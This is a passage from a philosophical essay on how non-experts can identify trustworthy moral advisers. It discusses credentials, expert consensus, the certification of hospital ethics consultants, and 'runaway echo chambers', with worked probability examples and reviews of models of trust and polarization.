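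This raises a difficulty for the Explainer case, in which a man trusts Judith because she explains things clearly and her explanations feel right. A good manipulator would seem the same to him. Nguyen adds that manipulators are harder to catch in morality and art, where bad reasoning doesn't cause obvious failures like a collapsed bridge, so people may never find out that they should stop trusting the feeling that an explanation is right.

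### Telling a teacher from a persuader

Scott's success in convincing the student depends more on being right than the cynic's does. Suppose the student starts out undecided about a question. If Scott would convince him 80% of the time when Scott is right and 20% of the time when Scott is wrong, being convinced should raise the student's confidence in Scott's answer from 50% to 80%. If the cynic would convince him 90% of the time whether the cynic is right or wrong, the student should stay at 50%, because being convinced is no evidence that the cynic is right, even though the cynic convinces him more often than Scott does.

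The student can get some idea of these figures by asking an adviser to argue both sides of several questions without revealing which side the adviser believes. If the student finds whichever case he hears last completely convincing, his own conviction is a poor guide to which side is right when this adviser is talking. He should then stop counting his changes of mind as evidence of the adviser's expertise, though the adviser may still be an expert as well as a brilliant advocate.

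If false clarity works by ending an inquiry early, another remedy is to continue it. The student could write down his own opinion before each meeting and reconsider the adviser's arguments a month later, when the pleasure of a new idea has worn off. He could also take the arguments to someone who rejects the conclusion, then bring the reply back to the adviser. Good arguments should hold up under this more often than bad ones. Kelly thinks the mere existence of opponents does not make their case stronger, but grants that people tend to underrate a position until they meet someone who holds it.

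How the adviser handles objections also matters. Nguyen draws on Endre Begby's account of speakers who warn their followers that critics will attack them. When the criticism arrives, it confirms the warning, and the followers trust the speaker more. If the cynic has told the student that respectable people will be shocked by his views because they are cowards, a shocked reply will only strengthen the student's trust in him. Scott's student should be able to say what kind of objection would change Scott's mind, and ideally remember a time when one did.

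He can also check what he can do without the adviser. After a year of visiting galleries with Xiu, her friend should sometimes notice the repeated green before she mentions it. This is good evidence when there is something to look at, such as a sleeve, but much weaker otherwise, because a pupil can become fluent in a false system too. The cynic's student will soon find it easy to explain any generous act as disguised selfishness, and this will feel like insight.

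Nguyen thinks people could learn to be suspicious of ideas that explain everything without effort, just as many have learned to be suspicious of snacks that are a little too delicious. He intends this suspicion as a reason to investigate further, which is sensible. If people treated clarity as a reason to disbelieve, they would hold it against Judith and every other good teacher, and they would favor gurus whose obscurity passes for depth.

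These precautions make a persuader's work harder, but they can't replace the student's own judgment. Nguyen concedes that people use their own abilities even when they assess how an agreement came about, so the experts they find are an extension of those abilities. The student still has to decide whether a critic's reply to the cynic is good, and if the cynic has already taught him to hear every appeal to kindness as sentimentality, he will probably decide it isn't.

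## Credentials, consensus and the search for a publicly accepted license

A student who can't tell whether his adviser is a Scott or a cynic could stop weighing arguments and look for evidence that doesn't depend on his own opinions, such as a diploma, a majority of specialists or the adviser's sources of income. Goldman lists five such sources of evidence: how the experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He was thinking mainly of scientists and expert witnesses, but other philosophers have applied the list to morality, as Martin Hoffmann did in *How to Identify Moral Experts?* (2012).

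### Winning the argument

A novice like the one listening to the two climatologists can seldom judge their arguments, but Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers all of her rival's evidence and the rival answers none of hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

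Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, argues that a debate may favor the side that is wrong. A flat-Earther debating a scientist has to prepare for only a few well-known arguments that the Earth is round, and his replies only have to sound plausible. The scientist has to prepare for an unlimited supply of bad arguments. If he hears one for the first time on stage and hesitates, he will look like the one who knows less.

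Grundmann points out that the novice could avoid this mistake by counting only good objections and correct replies, but he would need expertise to recognize them. A persuasive fraud who claims to repair cars will eventually have to get one running, but outsiders have no such test on a cognitive island, so a fraud there can go on winning debates for the rest of his career.

The philosopher David Matheson suggested looking at experts' intellectual character, such as whether they take opposing views seriously and admit past mistakes. Harris replies that pretenders often display these virtues more conspicuously than real experts do. A biologist who has answered the same objection for twenty years may refuse to discuss it again, while someone promoting a fringe theory may be eager to discuss any objection. Harris doubts that experts can solve this by behaving as outsiders expect, because a biologist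 who reopened every question would have less time for research.

### Counting the experts

A novice who wants to side with the majority of experts must first know who the experts are. Grundmann calls this a problem of circularity and tries to avoid it by having novices start with science as an institution. When science works properly, he says, it admits only trained or talented people, lets them compete openly and rewards rigor. Novices know this, so they can treat scientists as experts and then see what most of them believe. They should stop relying on that majority if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did when the state protected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity from criticism.

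This may work for science, but it is hard to copy on a cognitive island. A novice has some reason to think competition among scientists rewards accuracy, because it has produced vaccines and aircraft. Jazz critics and theologians also compete and criticize one another, but he has no similar reason to think the most accurate ones win.

Even a count of genuine experts can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru makes a mistake, they all make it, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

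Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem, which gives the effect of new evidence on the probability of a claim. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and then a second expert, Y, turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same. They also stay the same if Y follows X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The table shows what different second experts add, assuming that H starts at even odds and that anyone who thinks for himself is right 80% of the time.

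| Second expert who agrees | Effect on the odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% |
| A blind follower | × 1 | 80% |
| Someone who follows the first expert 40% of the time, right or wrong | × 1 | 80% |
| Someone who copies half the time and otherwise thinks independently | × 1.5 | 86% |
| Someone who always thinks independently | × 4 | 94% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent experts disagree with a leader and his hundred blind followers, and everyone is right 80% of the time, the chance that the three are right is 94%. An expert can start from another's reasons and still be independent, as long as he looks for objections the other missed and would give up the claim if one of them succeeded.

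Two philosophers have argued, against Goldman, that the number of experts who hold a view matters. David Coady argued in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that people who take their opinions from someone else may still have shown good judgment in choosing that person. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that a person who relies on a source can remain responsible for the belief by checking that the source is reliable and watching for evidence against it.

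A variation on the guru example shows how this could work. Suppose half of all gurus are right 90% of the time and the other half 50%, so an unknown guru has a 70% chance of being right. People who meet a good guru join him 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a poor one. If one person has met this guru and joined him, the chance that he is right rises to 77%. If a second person met him separately and also joined, it rises to 82%, even though neither follower questions what he says. The chance can never exceed 90%, however many people join, because their joining is evidence only that he is one of the good gurus.

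So Coady and Lackey have a point that is compatible with Goldman's formula. These followers are not non-discriminating reflectors, because they are more likely to have joined a guru who is right. But their agreement helps only if they can tell good gurus from poor ones. Complete novices on a cognitive island would join both kinds equally often, so the size of a guru's following would not be evidence of expertise. A moral teacher's popularity among people with some moral judgment is better evidence, though an outsider would have to know that they have it.

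Outsiders also struggle to know how independent a group of experts is. Levy notes that people who deny climate change often accept that most scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. A novice can't test this claim by checking whether the scientists rely on one another, because good scientists do. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory, for example, accepts it partly on trust. Levy thinks that only people who know a field well can tell when such reliance is excessive. Counting citations doesn't help much either, since a paper may go uncited because it is bad or because an in-group ignores its critics.

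### Degrees and ratings

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass trainees who have learned the methods that the examiners consider fundamental and who accept what the examiners regard as basic facts. Astrologers could award diplomas in the same way. A diploma is therefore good evidence of expertise only if the examiners are experts themselves.

Goldman's solution is to begin with a few people whose record novices can check. Anyone these people have trained probably has some of the same knowledge, and any colleagues they recommend are probably good too. For example, a car owner who sees that a few mechanics' repairs worked has some reason to trust the other mechanics they trained or recommend. On a cognitive island, novices cannot check anyone's record, so they have no more reason to trust the examiners than the candidates. Long training does not guarantee expertise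 either. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health profession, in which credentials mattered a great deal although the evidence of expertise was poor.

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that ordinary citizens can judge scientists well enough to take part in decisions that depend on science. According to Levy, she ranks people by their position in a hierarchy that anyone can look up online. It rises from people with a bachelor's degree to those with a master's, those with a doctorate, active researchers, and winners of major grants and prizes. Grundmann lists her warning signs, which include a history of fraud, misrepresenting opponents, citing only favorable evidence and avoiding peer review. She also recommends looking for a consensus among experts.

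Levy objects that both sides in persistent disputes usually have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners against mainstream climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Such campaigners have also created their own institutions and prizes. Harris adds that experts may be able to tell real credentialing bodies from phony ones, but novices will find it far harder.

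Anderson's ranking is of little use on a cognitive island, for the same reason as any other credential. Her warning signs are more useful. If a moral philosopher attributes a claim to an opponent who never made it, anyone who reads both books can find out. Such a misattribution is a good reason to look for a different adviser, though it doesn't show that the philosopher is wrong about the question or that the opponent is right.

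### Money and motives

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect experts. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. A research community competing for money might habitually exaggerate its findings to outsiders, who would find this very hard to detect.

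Levy thinks novices can't use even this kind of evidence reliably when each side accuses the other. Climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige, and a novice may not know whether these bias them less than oil money biases their critics. Corrupt funding can also look innocent. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The findings were true, but they drew attention away from cigarettes.

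Still, a novice can use evidence about motives even on a cognitive island. In a slaveholding town, the minister, the judge and the newspaper editor might all have profited from slavery. A visitor with no moral theory could see that they had a reason to find it acceptable, which made their agreement weak evidence. But advice against one's own interests, like a surgeon's recommendation against surgery, shows only that the adviser is probably honest.

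### Past answers

A novice on a cognitive island has no way to score an adviser's past answers, but Levy thinks that track records often show less than people expect, even where tests exist. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the brakes work, you know that she can replace brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. You could ask how often your friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but your friends may drive differently.

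Judging experts by their results is even harder in public policy. To evaluate those who recommended lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, a novice would have to know how many deaths the lockdowns prevented and how many they caused by damaging the economy. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected deaths. One study linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession. Novices can't use results to decide which expert was right when experts disagree about what the results were.

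Levy adds that where a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. This seems right for long public controversies but is less convincing for private choices. Everyone may agree that mechanics can repair cars, but a newcomer to town still has to find a good one.

### Giving up on advice for novices

Levy concludes that philosophers should abandon the novice/expert problem. He compares novices who try to solve it with "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field. A virologist who decides for herself whether a lockdown was worth its economic cost is trespassing, and her opinion is unreliable even though she is an expert on viruses. In Levy's view, a novice who decides whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of funding is corrupting, makes the same kind of judgment with even less training.

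The comparison fits some of Goldman's evidence better than the rest. A patient can find out that her doctor earns a commission on a drug without judging any medical question. Levy himself accepts that reminding people to check for conflicts of interest sometimes helps, but only if they already trust the right sources. If a man's only information about climate scientists comes from a television channel that calls them corrupt, checking for conflicts of interest will make him trust them less.

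Levy would rather change people's surroundings than give them more advice. As societies grew, buyers and sellers could no longer rely on knowing one another and came to depend on regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants similar arrangements that would give reliable sources a wider audience and make genuine experts more prominent than charlatans.

Licensing might work in fields where inspectors can test what they approve, as they can weigh a loaf of bread. To license moral advisers, the designers of the system would have to decide who the genuine experts were, and people with different moral views would have to accept that decision.

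### Why morality has no eye exam

Nguyen calls a generally accepted way of evaluating experts a "public license". If both sides in a dispute accept one, they can ask the licensed experts to settle the dispute. He takes the problem of identifying experts from Sarah McGrath, who argues that they are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, one that is not itself seriously controversial. In an eye exam, for example, a patient who misreads a letter can walk up to the chart and see the mistake, and so can everyone else in the room. McGrath thinks there is no comparable way to find out whose moral vision is defective.

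This is part of a broader argument about moral knowledge. Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that McGrath calls your belief controversial if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. McGrath argues that controversial beliefs are not knowledge, so you don't know that a controversial moral belief is true. An independent check could give you a reason to think that the other person is mistaken.

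Benjamin Sherman challenges this argument in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, arguing that people may have reason to think they are better placed than those who disagree with them. If so, their beliefs are not controversial in McGrath's sense. For example, a woman who has spent years caring for people with dementia may reasonably think that she understands what they want better than a politician who has never met one. But the politician may reply that she is too close to her patients to be objective. Her advantage can justify her confidence without persuading him to accept her as a judge, so Sherman's challenge supports private moral knowledge more than it supports a public license.

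Nguyen rejects Cholbi's argument that people can never find a moral expert for themselves, but he thinks McGrath is right that they can't agree on a license. On a cognitive island, people judge experts by using their own abilities in the field, so people with different moral sensibilities will choose different experts. They may even agree on who the experts are and still be unable to use them, as when libertarians and progressives accept the same list of professional economists but trust different parts of it. Nguyen allows that a community whose members have similar moral views could have its own license, but he thinks a universal one is impossible as long as morality is an island and people disagree about it substantially.

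The word "impossible" is a little too strong if a license only needs general acceptance. People with very different views might all accept the same oracle out of habit or fear, but this would not make the oracle an expert. Nguyen's conclusion is more convincing for a license that people accept on evidence that it picks out good judges.

People can sometimes settle a dispute without an expert. A company and a union can each name an arbitrator, let those two choose a third, and agree in advance to obey the majority. Both sides can accept this because it treats them equally, even if neither believes the arbitrators know more about fairness than anyone else.

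### What a license could certify

A license might also cover only the parts of a field that people agree on. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments. Lackey points out that people who disagree completely about the morality of abortion mostly agree on what the central issues are, including the rights of the mother and whether a fetus is a person. Opponents could therefore agree that someone knows the debate well without agreeing that she is right.

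How much a license has to prove also depends on how people use it. Lackey reports an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support her view that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons. Subjects predict the next flash of a light that is green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 63% of the time. Someone who sometimes overrules a better judge without a special reason loses accuracy in the same way.

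The rats' strategy depends on knowing which color is more common. If people trusted a license holder this much, nothing they already knew would protect them when the examiners had chosen badly. Weighing the holder's advice along with their other evidence, as Lackey recommends, would reduce the harm from the examiners' mistakes.

### Certifying ethics consultants

American hospitals use ethics consultants mainly as advisers. Patients, relatives and staff can ask for a consultation when they disagree about, for example, whether to turn off a ventilator. For a long time, hospitals could choose anyone to do this work. In a national survey published in 2007, Ellen Fox, Sarah Myers and Robert Pearlman found that only about 5% of the people doing it had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics.

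In 2018 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities introduced a certificate for healthcare ethics consultants. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience. They take a multiple-choice examination on gathering the facts of a case, analyzing the ethical problem, conducting the consultation and evaluating the service.

Some of these questions are not on a cognitive island. One example is who has the legal authority to decide for an unconscious patient who left no instructions. A lawyer could check the answer, and people with opposite views about euthanasia could accept it.

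Other questions are harder to separate from moral opinion. Suppose a daughter asks the doctors not to tell her father that he is dying. Most American bioethicists would probably say that someone should ask the father how much he wants to know. A family that believes children should spare their parents such news might consider the question cruel. If an examination treats the bioethicists' answer as correct, a candidate who passes has shown that she knows what the profession thinks. That is useful to a hospital, but her passing is not independent evidence that the examiners are right.

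A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a consultant can calm an angry family or notice that a quiet patient is frightened. In 2013, Eric Kodish, Joseph Fins and colleagues described an earlier plan by the society, under which reviewers would have read a portfolio of each candidate's work and then examined her orally. The reviewers would have learned more about how she dealt with real people, but they would have had to use their own moral judgment to decide whether she had handled the cases well, so the plan would not have solved McGrath's problem.

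Defenders of certification can reply that it isn't supposed to identify people with superior moral judgment. The society's guidelines describe consultants as facilitators who explain which options are ethically and legally acceptable and help the people involved choose among them. A minimum standard protects patients from consultants who don't know the law or who impose their own values. This is a good case for the examination, and it doesn't require anyone to have found the true moral theory.

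However, somebody still has to decide which options are acceptable. The philosopher and physician H. Tristram Engelhardt argued that people without shared moral commitments are "moral strangers" and that no neutral standard can settle their disagreements. A hospital can partly avoid this difficulty by relying on the law, which binds its patients whether or not they approve. Patients can then accept the consultant's list of options as they would accept an arbitrator's ruling, without believing that it is morally right.

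In the case of the 60-year-old woman who asked to stop dialysis, a certified consultant should know how doctors assess whether a patient can make her own decisions, and which laws apply if she can't. But suppose the doctors decide that she can't, nobody knows what she would have wanted, and her two sons disagree about whether a few more years on dialysis would be good for her. The certificate gives neither son much reason to prefer the consultant's opinion on that question to his own.

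## How choosing experts can multiply one's own errors

Since the certificate can't settle the question, each son will probably ask someone whose moral judgment he already respects. This will help a son whose judgment is fairly good. Nguyen worries about people whose judgment is bad, because they will respect the wrong advisers. An enraged racist looking for guidance will probably choose someone even more fanatical. A very selfish man may find that Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, expresses his views better than he can, and start treating her books as scripture.

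Nguyen calls this trap a runaway echo chamber. A person is in danger of it when three things are true:

1. She relies on other experts to check and strengthen her own abilities and beliefs.
2. She uses those same abilities and beliefs to judge who the experts are.
3. No check that is independent of her own abilities would reveal that she or her experts had gone wrong.

The first two are true of most people who take advice on a subject they know something about, and on a cognitive island the third is true as well.

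One of Nguyen's examples is a man who admires pick-up artists, instructors who teach men to lie to and manipulate women for sex. He already thinks this sort of lying is clever, so the instructors seem wise to him. When a lie troubles him, he asks them for advice, and they tell him that his scruples are a weakness. He lies more easily after that, and a friend who objects seems even more naive to him. He will choose his next adviser with worse judgment than he had the first time.

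If he had picked a bad teacher of car repair in the same way, his cars wouldn't start. Nguyen admits that a person could be so confused about everything that even this would not help, and cites Fred Dretske's point that a brain in a vat would end up with false beliefs however carefully it reasoned. But on the cognitive mainland, people can usually detect a failure in one ability by using their others, while on an island they could detect it only by using the ability that has failed.

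### Manipulation, missing news and unequal scrutiny

Most writing on echo chambers is about distrust of outsiders, not about how choosing experts can multiply one's own errors. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's book *Echo Chamber* (2008) studied the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and their audiences. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media as corrupt, gave his listeners a private vocabulary, and explained away critics in ways that made them seem dishonest. Nguyen builds on this work in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, defining an echo chamber as a community that trusts its members far more than outsiders because it has discredited the outsiders. Members must share some core beliefs, including beliefs that justify this distrust.

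Somebody usually builds or maintains an echo chamber like Limbaugh's because it gives him power. A runaway echo chamber needs no such person, since it can form around one person who is sincerely looking for good advice. Nguyen therefore calls it "personal", though several people with similar flaws may find one another and make each other worse. Limbaugh's audience also held views on climate and medicine, which outsiders can partly test. Jamieson and Cappella argue that these views survived contrary evidence partly because listeners preferred comfort to critical thinking. The pick-up artists' pupil isn't ignoring contrary evidence, because he has no such test of what he is taught.

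Filter bubbles are different again. Eli Pariser used this term for what happens when software selects news to match what a person has already clicked on. People in a filter bubble lack information, so showing them what they have missed should help. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what people read on an experimental news platform and found that a partisan who opened 100 articles would, on average, choose 36 from sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from hostile ones. This is evidence against filter bubbles, at least on that platform, but it is only weak evidence about echo chambers of either kind, since people can read an article from a hostile source without believing it.

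Thomas Kelly describes a third process, called belief polarization. People examine arguments against their views more critically than arguments for them, so they find more flaws in opposing arguments and become surer of themselves. Kelly suggests that they could reduce this effect by being equally critical of both sides. That would not solve the pupil's problem, because he would be applying the same bad standard to both sides. He could examine his instructors' arguments as severely as his friend's and still prefer the instructors.

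### Whether the trap requires a vice

Nguyen finds runaway echo chambers more frightening than the manipulated kind because people can fall into them without being lazy, gullible or dishonest. They ask for second opinions, consult people they have reason to respect, and take corroboration seriously. The teacher in Faster and the woman in Corroborate rely on these habits.

One step in the loop does look like a mistake, though. Nguyen gives the example of someone who thinks the Paleo diet is best and gathers trusted peers because they think so too. His selection guaranteed their agreement about Paleo, so it should add little to his confidence, even if each peer reached the view alone. The pupil who chose his instructors for their views on lying should discount their agreement about lying in the same way.

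Dorst makes a related point in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* about attempts to explain political polarization by treating people as perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction she can predict. If you can foresee that a year among your new friends will make you surer of socialism, you should either be surer now or discount what they are going to tell you. People's political beliefs often do move predictably, so Dorst thinks the standard rational models explain many features of polarization but not all.

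So a careful person could avoid gaining confidence from the agreement of experts she chose because they agreed with her. She would still be in trouble on new questions. The pupil might rightly ignore his instructors' agreement with him about lying and then ask them how to treat his aging mother. He has no opinion about this, so their answer doesn't look like a repetition of his own views. Nguyen is therefore right that the trap needs no serious vice, but part of its force comes from counting such agreement as evidence, an error that people could learn to avoid.

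### The trap in numbers

Ruth, the school principal who judged 100 complaints from parents, could tell from how often she and her colleague Omar agreed that he was the better judge. The same calculation misleads her badly if she is wrong about her own accuracy. For example, again with invented numbers, she might believe her accuracy is 0.7 when it is really 0.3.

Someone who guessed would be right half the time, so ignorance alone can't explain Ruth's accuracy of 0.3. She must be following a bad principle. For example, she might apologize to parents who threaten to sue and dismiss the polite ones, although the polite ones usually have the better case.

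Omar's accuracy is 0.9. If his errors are independent of hers, they will agree on a share of complaints equal to

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Ruth puts this into the formula for an adviser's accuracy, along with the accuracy of 0.7 she believes she has, and gets (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.1. She concludes that Omar is hopeless. Another colleague, Victor, actually has an accuracy of 0.1. He agrees with her on 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 of the complaints, so she calculates his accuracy as 0.9.

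| Adviser's real accuracy | How often the adviser agrees with Ruth | Accuracy that Ruth calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Omar) | 34% | 10% |
| 70% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 10% (Victor) | 66% | 90% |

Ruth has ranked her colleagues in exactly the wrong order, so she asks Victor to check her decisions. He agrees with her on 66 of 100 complaints, and each time she becomes 95% confident that they are both right. They are right on only 3 of the 66. When he disagrees, she defers to him, as she should if he were the better judge. On those 34 complaints, she was right on 27 and Victor is right on 7. Taking his advice lowers her accuracy from 30% to 10%.

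If she also learns to think as he does, her next choice will be worse informed than the first. She will believe she is right 90% of the time but will actually be right 10% of the time. An adviser like Omar will agree with her on only 18% of complaints, and one like Victor on 82%. The gap between them will be 64 points, up from 32 when she first chose.

Judging more complaints won't reveal the mistake. Ruth sees the same figures she would see if she were right 70% of the time, Victor 90% and Omar 10%, so a larger sample only makes her more certain of the wrong ranking.

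An adviser like Victor can be wrong nine times out of ten without being stupid, just by applying Ruth's bad principle more consistently than she does.

### Simulated people who learn whom to trust

Ruth's ranking reverses only if her judgment is worse than guessing. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that a much smaller flaw can do similar damage. In their mathematical model, a person wants to know the truth about a long series of political questions, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. On each question, she forms a rough opinion by her own reasoning and receives a report from at least one news source. She never learns the true answer, so she judges each source by how closely its reports match her own opinions.

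She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Her only mistake is being certain that her reasoning is unbiased when it leans slightly toward the conservative or the liberal answer.

Her mistake matters so much because her reasoning is weak. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as a correlation with the truth, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. She knows that even a perfect source would then match her reasoning at only 0.1, so she divides a source's match by 0.1 to infer its accuracy. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 will match her reasoning at 0.06, and she correctly infers 0.6. A partisan source just repeats the conservative answer, which in this example has no connection to the truth. If her reasoning leans toward that answer with a correlation of 0.08,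 she infers that the partisan source has an accuracy of 0.8.

She therefore trusts a source with no information more than a fairly good one. In the full model, she may also come to overestimate her own reasoning, and she generally starts each new question expecting her own side to be right.

Gentzkow and colleagues also find that partisans can disagree about as much when everyone sees a range of sources as when they see only sources from their own side, and that adding sources can increase disagreement. This fits Nguyen's view that exposure to other sources won't correct misplaced trust on its own. But when everyone sees the same unbiased source, disagreement usually stays small, even among biased people.

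The results describe what people come to believe in the very long run. To measure a correlation of 0.08 give or take 0.02, the person in my example would need about 2,500 questions. With far fewer, luck would matter more than her slant. The results also depend on people being very sure of their own fairness. The main results hold if people suspect they have a small bias, but Gentzkow and colleagues do not claim the same for people who seriously consider that they may have a large one.

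Erik Olsson's simulations are about groups of people who learn to trust one another. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, describes Laputa, a program that he developed with Staffan Angere. Its simulated inquirers are all trying to find out whether a single claim is true. They can investigate for themselves or receive messages from others, who normally send one only when they are confident enough. After each message, an inquirer revises both her confidence in the claim and her trust in the sender. If c is her confidence and t is the chance she gives the sender of being right, a message in favor of the claim raises her confidence to

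ct / (ct + (1 − c)(1 − t)).

Suppose she is 70% confident in the claim. She thinks the sender is equally likely to be a good source who is right 90% of the time or a bad one who is right 30% of the time, so she gives him a 60% chance of being right. If he supports the claim, her confidence rises to 78% and her trust in him to 67%. If he opposes it, they fall to 61% and 52%. She trusts him less for disagreeing because she already thought the claim was probably true, so a message against it is some evidence that he is a bad source.

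But if she already distrusts a sender, his disagreement makes her more confident in the claim, and she trusts him even less.

Olsson found that simulated groups whose members start out leaning the same way end up with more extreme views in that direction. Their trust in one another grows as they agree, so each new message carries more weight. Under other conditions, the members adopt opposite views. If an inquirer starts out thinking that a claim is unlikely and is not very sure of her own methods, correct results in its favor may convince her that her methods are bad. She then treats each further correct result as evidence against the claim.

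In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) found that Laputa's groups polarize under a broad range of circumstances. They concluded that such inquirers cannot respond to evidence about how well they have handled their evidence, as real reasoners can. A real person might notice, for instance, that her friends are repeating what she told them last month. Laputa's inquirers treat messages that arrive together as independent. Olsson makes this more reasonable by interpreting each message as a new argument, but real groups of friends tend to repeat the same few arguments.

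In other models, trust depends directly on how similar people's beliefs are. Bouwknegt's *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* describes one by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, in which simulated researchers run honest experiments and share all their results with each other. They give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs are further from their own. Often one group settles on the truth, while another settles on a falsehood and stops believing the first group's results.

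Bouwknegt also reports Endre Begby's argument that this way of trusting can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for thinking that fruit is healthy has some reason to doubt a stranger who says that apples are poisonous. That is true, but the value of the practice depends on the quality of those grounds, and a person on a cognitive island has trouble checking hers.

All these models show how errors could grow among sincere people, but not how often this happens. *Epistemic Factionalization* (2020), a later paper on the same kind of model, describes its method as "how possibly" modeling, which means looking for the minimal conditions that could produce a phenomenon, without determining what usually produces it.

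### Is the trap inevitable?

Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are "inevitable and inescapable" on true cognitive islands. He expects one to arise around anyone whose abilities or starting beliefs are flawed. Elsewhere in the paper he makes the weaker claim that self-correction works as long as a person's abilities are generally more right than wrong. The weaker claim is much more plausible, since everyone's moral abilities are flawed to some extent.

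Ruth's example supports the weaker claim. Suppose she believes that her accuracy is 0.7 when it is really 0.55. Omar will agree with her on 54% of complaints and Victor on 46%, so she will calculate accuracies of 0.6 for Omar and 0.4 for Victor. She has ranked them correctly, but she still thinks Omar is less accurate than she is, so she will probably ignore him and her own accuracy will stay at 0.55.

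People who are mostly right can still go wrong by choosing advisers who share their particular mistakes, as Gentzkow's slightly biased news readers do. Suppose Ruth is right about 70 complaints, and a third colleague agrees with her on 90, including all 30 that she gets wrong. His accuracy is only 60%, but anyone who simply counts agreements will prefer him to Omar, who agrees with her on 66. The 90 agreements should make Ruth suspicious, because someone whose errors were independent of hers would hardly ever agree with her that often.

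Real flaws also tend to be worse on some topics than on others. Suppose that Ruth is right about 85% of ordinary complaints but only 20% of complaints about racism. Omar is right about 90% of both kinds. Victor, in this version, is right about 70% of ordinary complaints and 10% of those about racism. Assuming independent errors again, she will agree with them this often:

| Complaints | Agreement with Omar | Agreement with Victor |
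|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 64% |
| About racism | 26% | 74% |

She will choose Omar if she judges her colleagues by the ordinary complaints, and Victor if she judges them by the complaints about racism. Omar will disagree with her about most of the complaints about racism, which gives her a chance to find out what is wrong, much as the man in Blind Spot learned from Jed about his costume.

Nguyen admits to using tests of the second kind. He says that if someone supports conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation, he will no longer trust that person on any moral or social topic. Such a test saves a lot of time, and it works well if the person using it is right about the topic being tested. But someone who uses a prejudice as the test will reject the people who could correct it.

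Judging people by their views on several topics can also spread errors from one topic to another. In *Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated people investigate more than one question and distrust evidence from those whose beliefs differ from theirs. They tend to divide into factions whose members agree about all the questions, even though the questions are unrelated. Someone who joins a group because it is right about one question may pick up its mistakes about other questions.

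People don't choose everyone who influences them. Parents, classmates, neighbors and colleagues can change a person's mind without passing any test of expertise. A man may despise his sister-in-law's opinions for years, then start to take them seriously after seeing her care for his dying brother. Nguyen mentions that social media and political websites could speed up the multiplying of errors by giving people more choice over whom they hear from. If so, people with less choice should be somewhat safer.

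### Listening to everyone

If the trouble comes from using bad judgment to choose advisers, one remedy is to stop choosing among them. Nguyen discusses a computer model that the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner (2014) used to test a principle called Impartiality. People who follow it let everybody influence them, without first filtering out those who seem unreliable.

Impartiality led to true beliefs only when the model included the assumption that confident people were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs were most deeply entrenched. For example, in a village where 60 people weakly believe something true and 40 are certain of the opposite, the 40 will eventually win if everyone talks to everyone and the unsure give way to the sure. The truth would win by the same process if the 60 were the certain ones.

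Nguyen calls the assumption about confidence wildly implausible. That is too strong for everyday matters. People who are sure of the way to the station usually know it, because if they had been wrong, they would have missed trains and found out. On a cognitive island, overconfident people don't find out about their mistakes this way, so there is much less reason to expect the surest people to be the best judges.

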